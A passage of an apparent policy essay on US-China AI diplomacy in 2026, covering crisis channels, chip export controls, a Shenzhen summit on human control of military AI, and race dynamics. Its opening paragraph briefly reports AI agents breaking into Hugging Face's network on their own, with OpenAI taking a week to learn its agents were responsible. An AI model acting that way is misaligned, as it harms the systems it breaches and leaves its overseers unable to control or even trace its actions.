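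A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network on their own, as others broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick call would help, but only if the American company knew that its agents were responsible, which took OpenAI a week to find out in July.

By November the talks had become a little broader. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russia's state-owned Sputnik, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). HeadTopics said the rule required licences for shipments of such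 chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except by companies based in the United States. Anthropic had asked for something similar in May. China objected to the rule and threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, for the third time that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it addresses one of the ways Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war. However, China said more vaguely that AI should stay under human control, and neither side explained how anyone would check.

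The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough from the meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Anthropic similarly expects talks to go best when the American lead is large. But a country that sees no hope of catching up has less to offer in a bargain, and in one of the race models, too wide a gap can prevent an agreement.

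Diplomacy in 2026 showed that the two governments can discuss accidents, terrorists and military command while they compete, but they haven't yet shown that they can slow the competition. Both could keep every promise they announced that year and still train more capable models as fast as their chips allowed. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the problem is trust, the talks may help by letting each side see the other keep its word, but the chip controls will make China doubt that the United States wants anything short of a permanent lead.

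The two countries could first test this with a small limit on training that each side could check, with an end date in case the other broke it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
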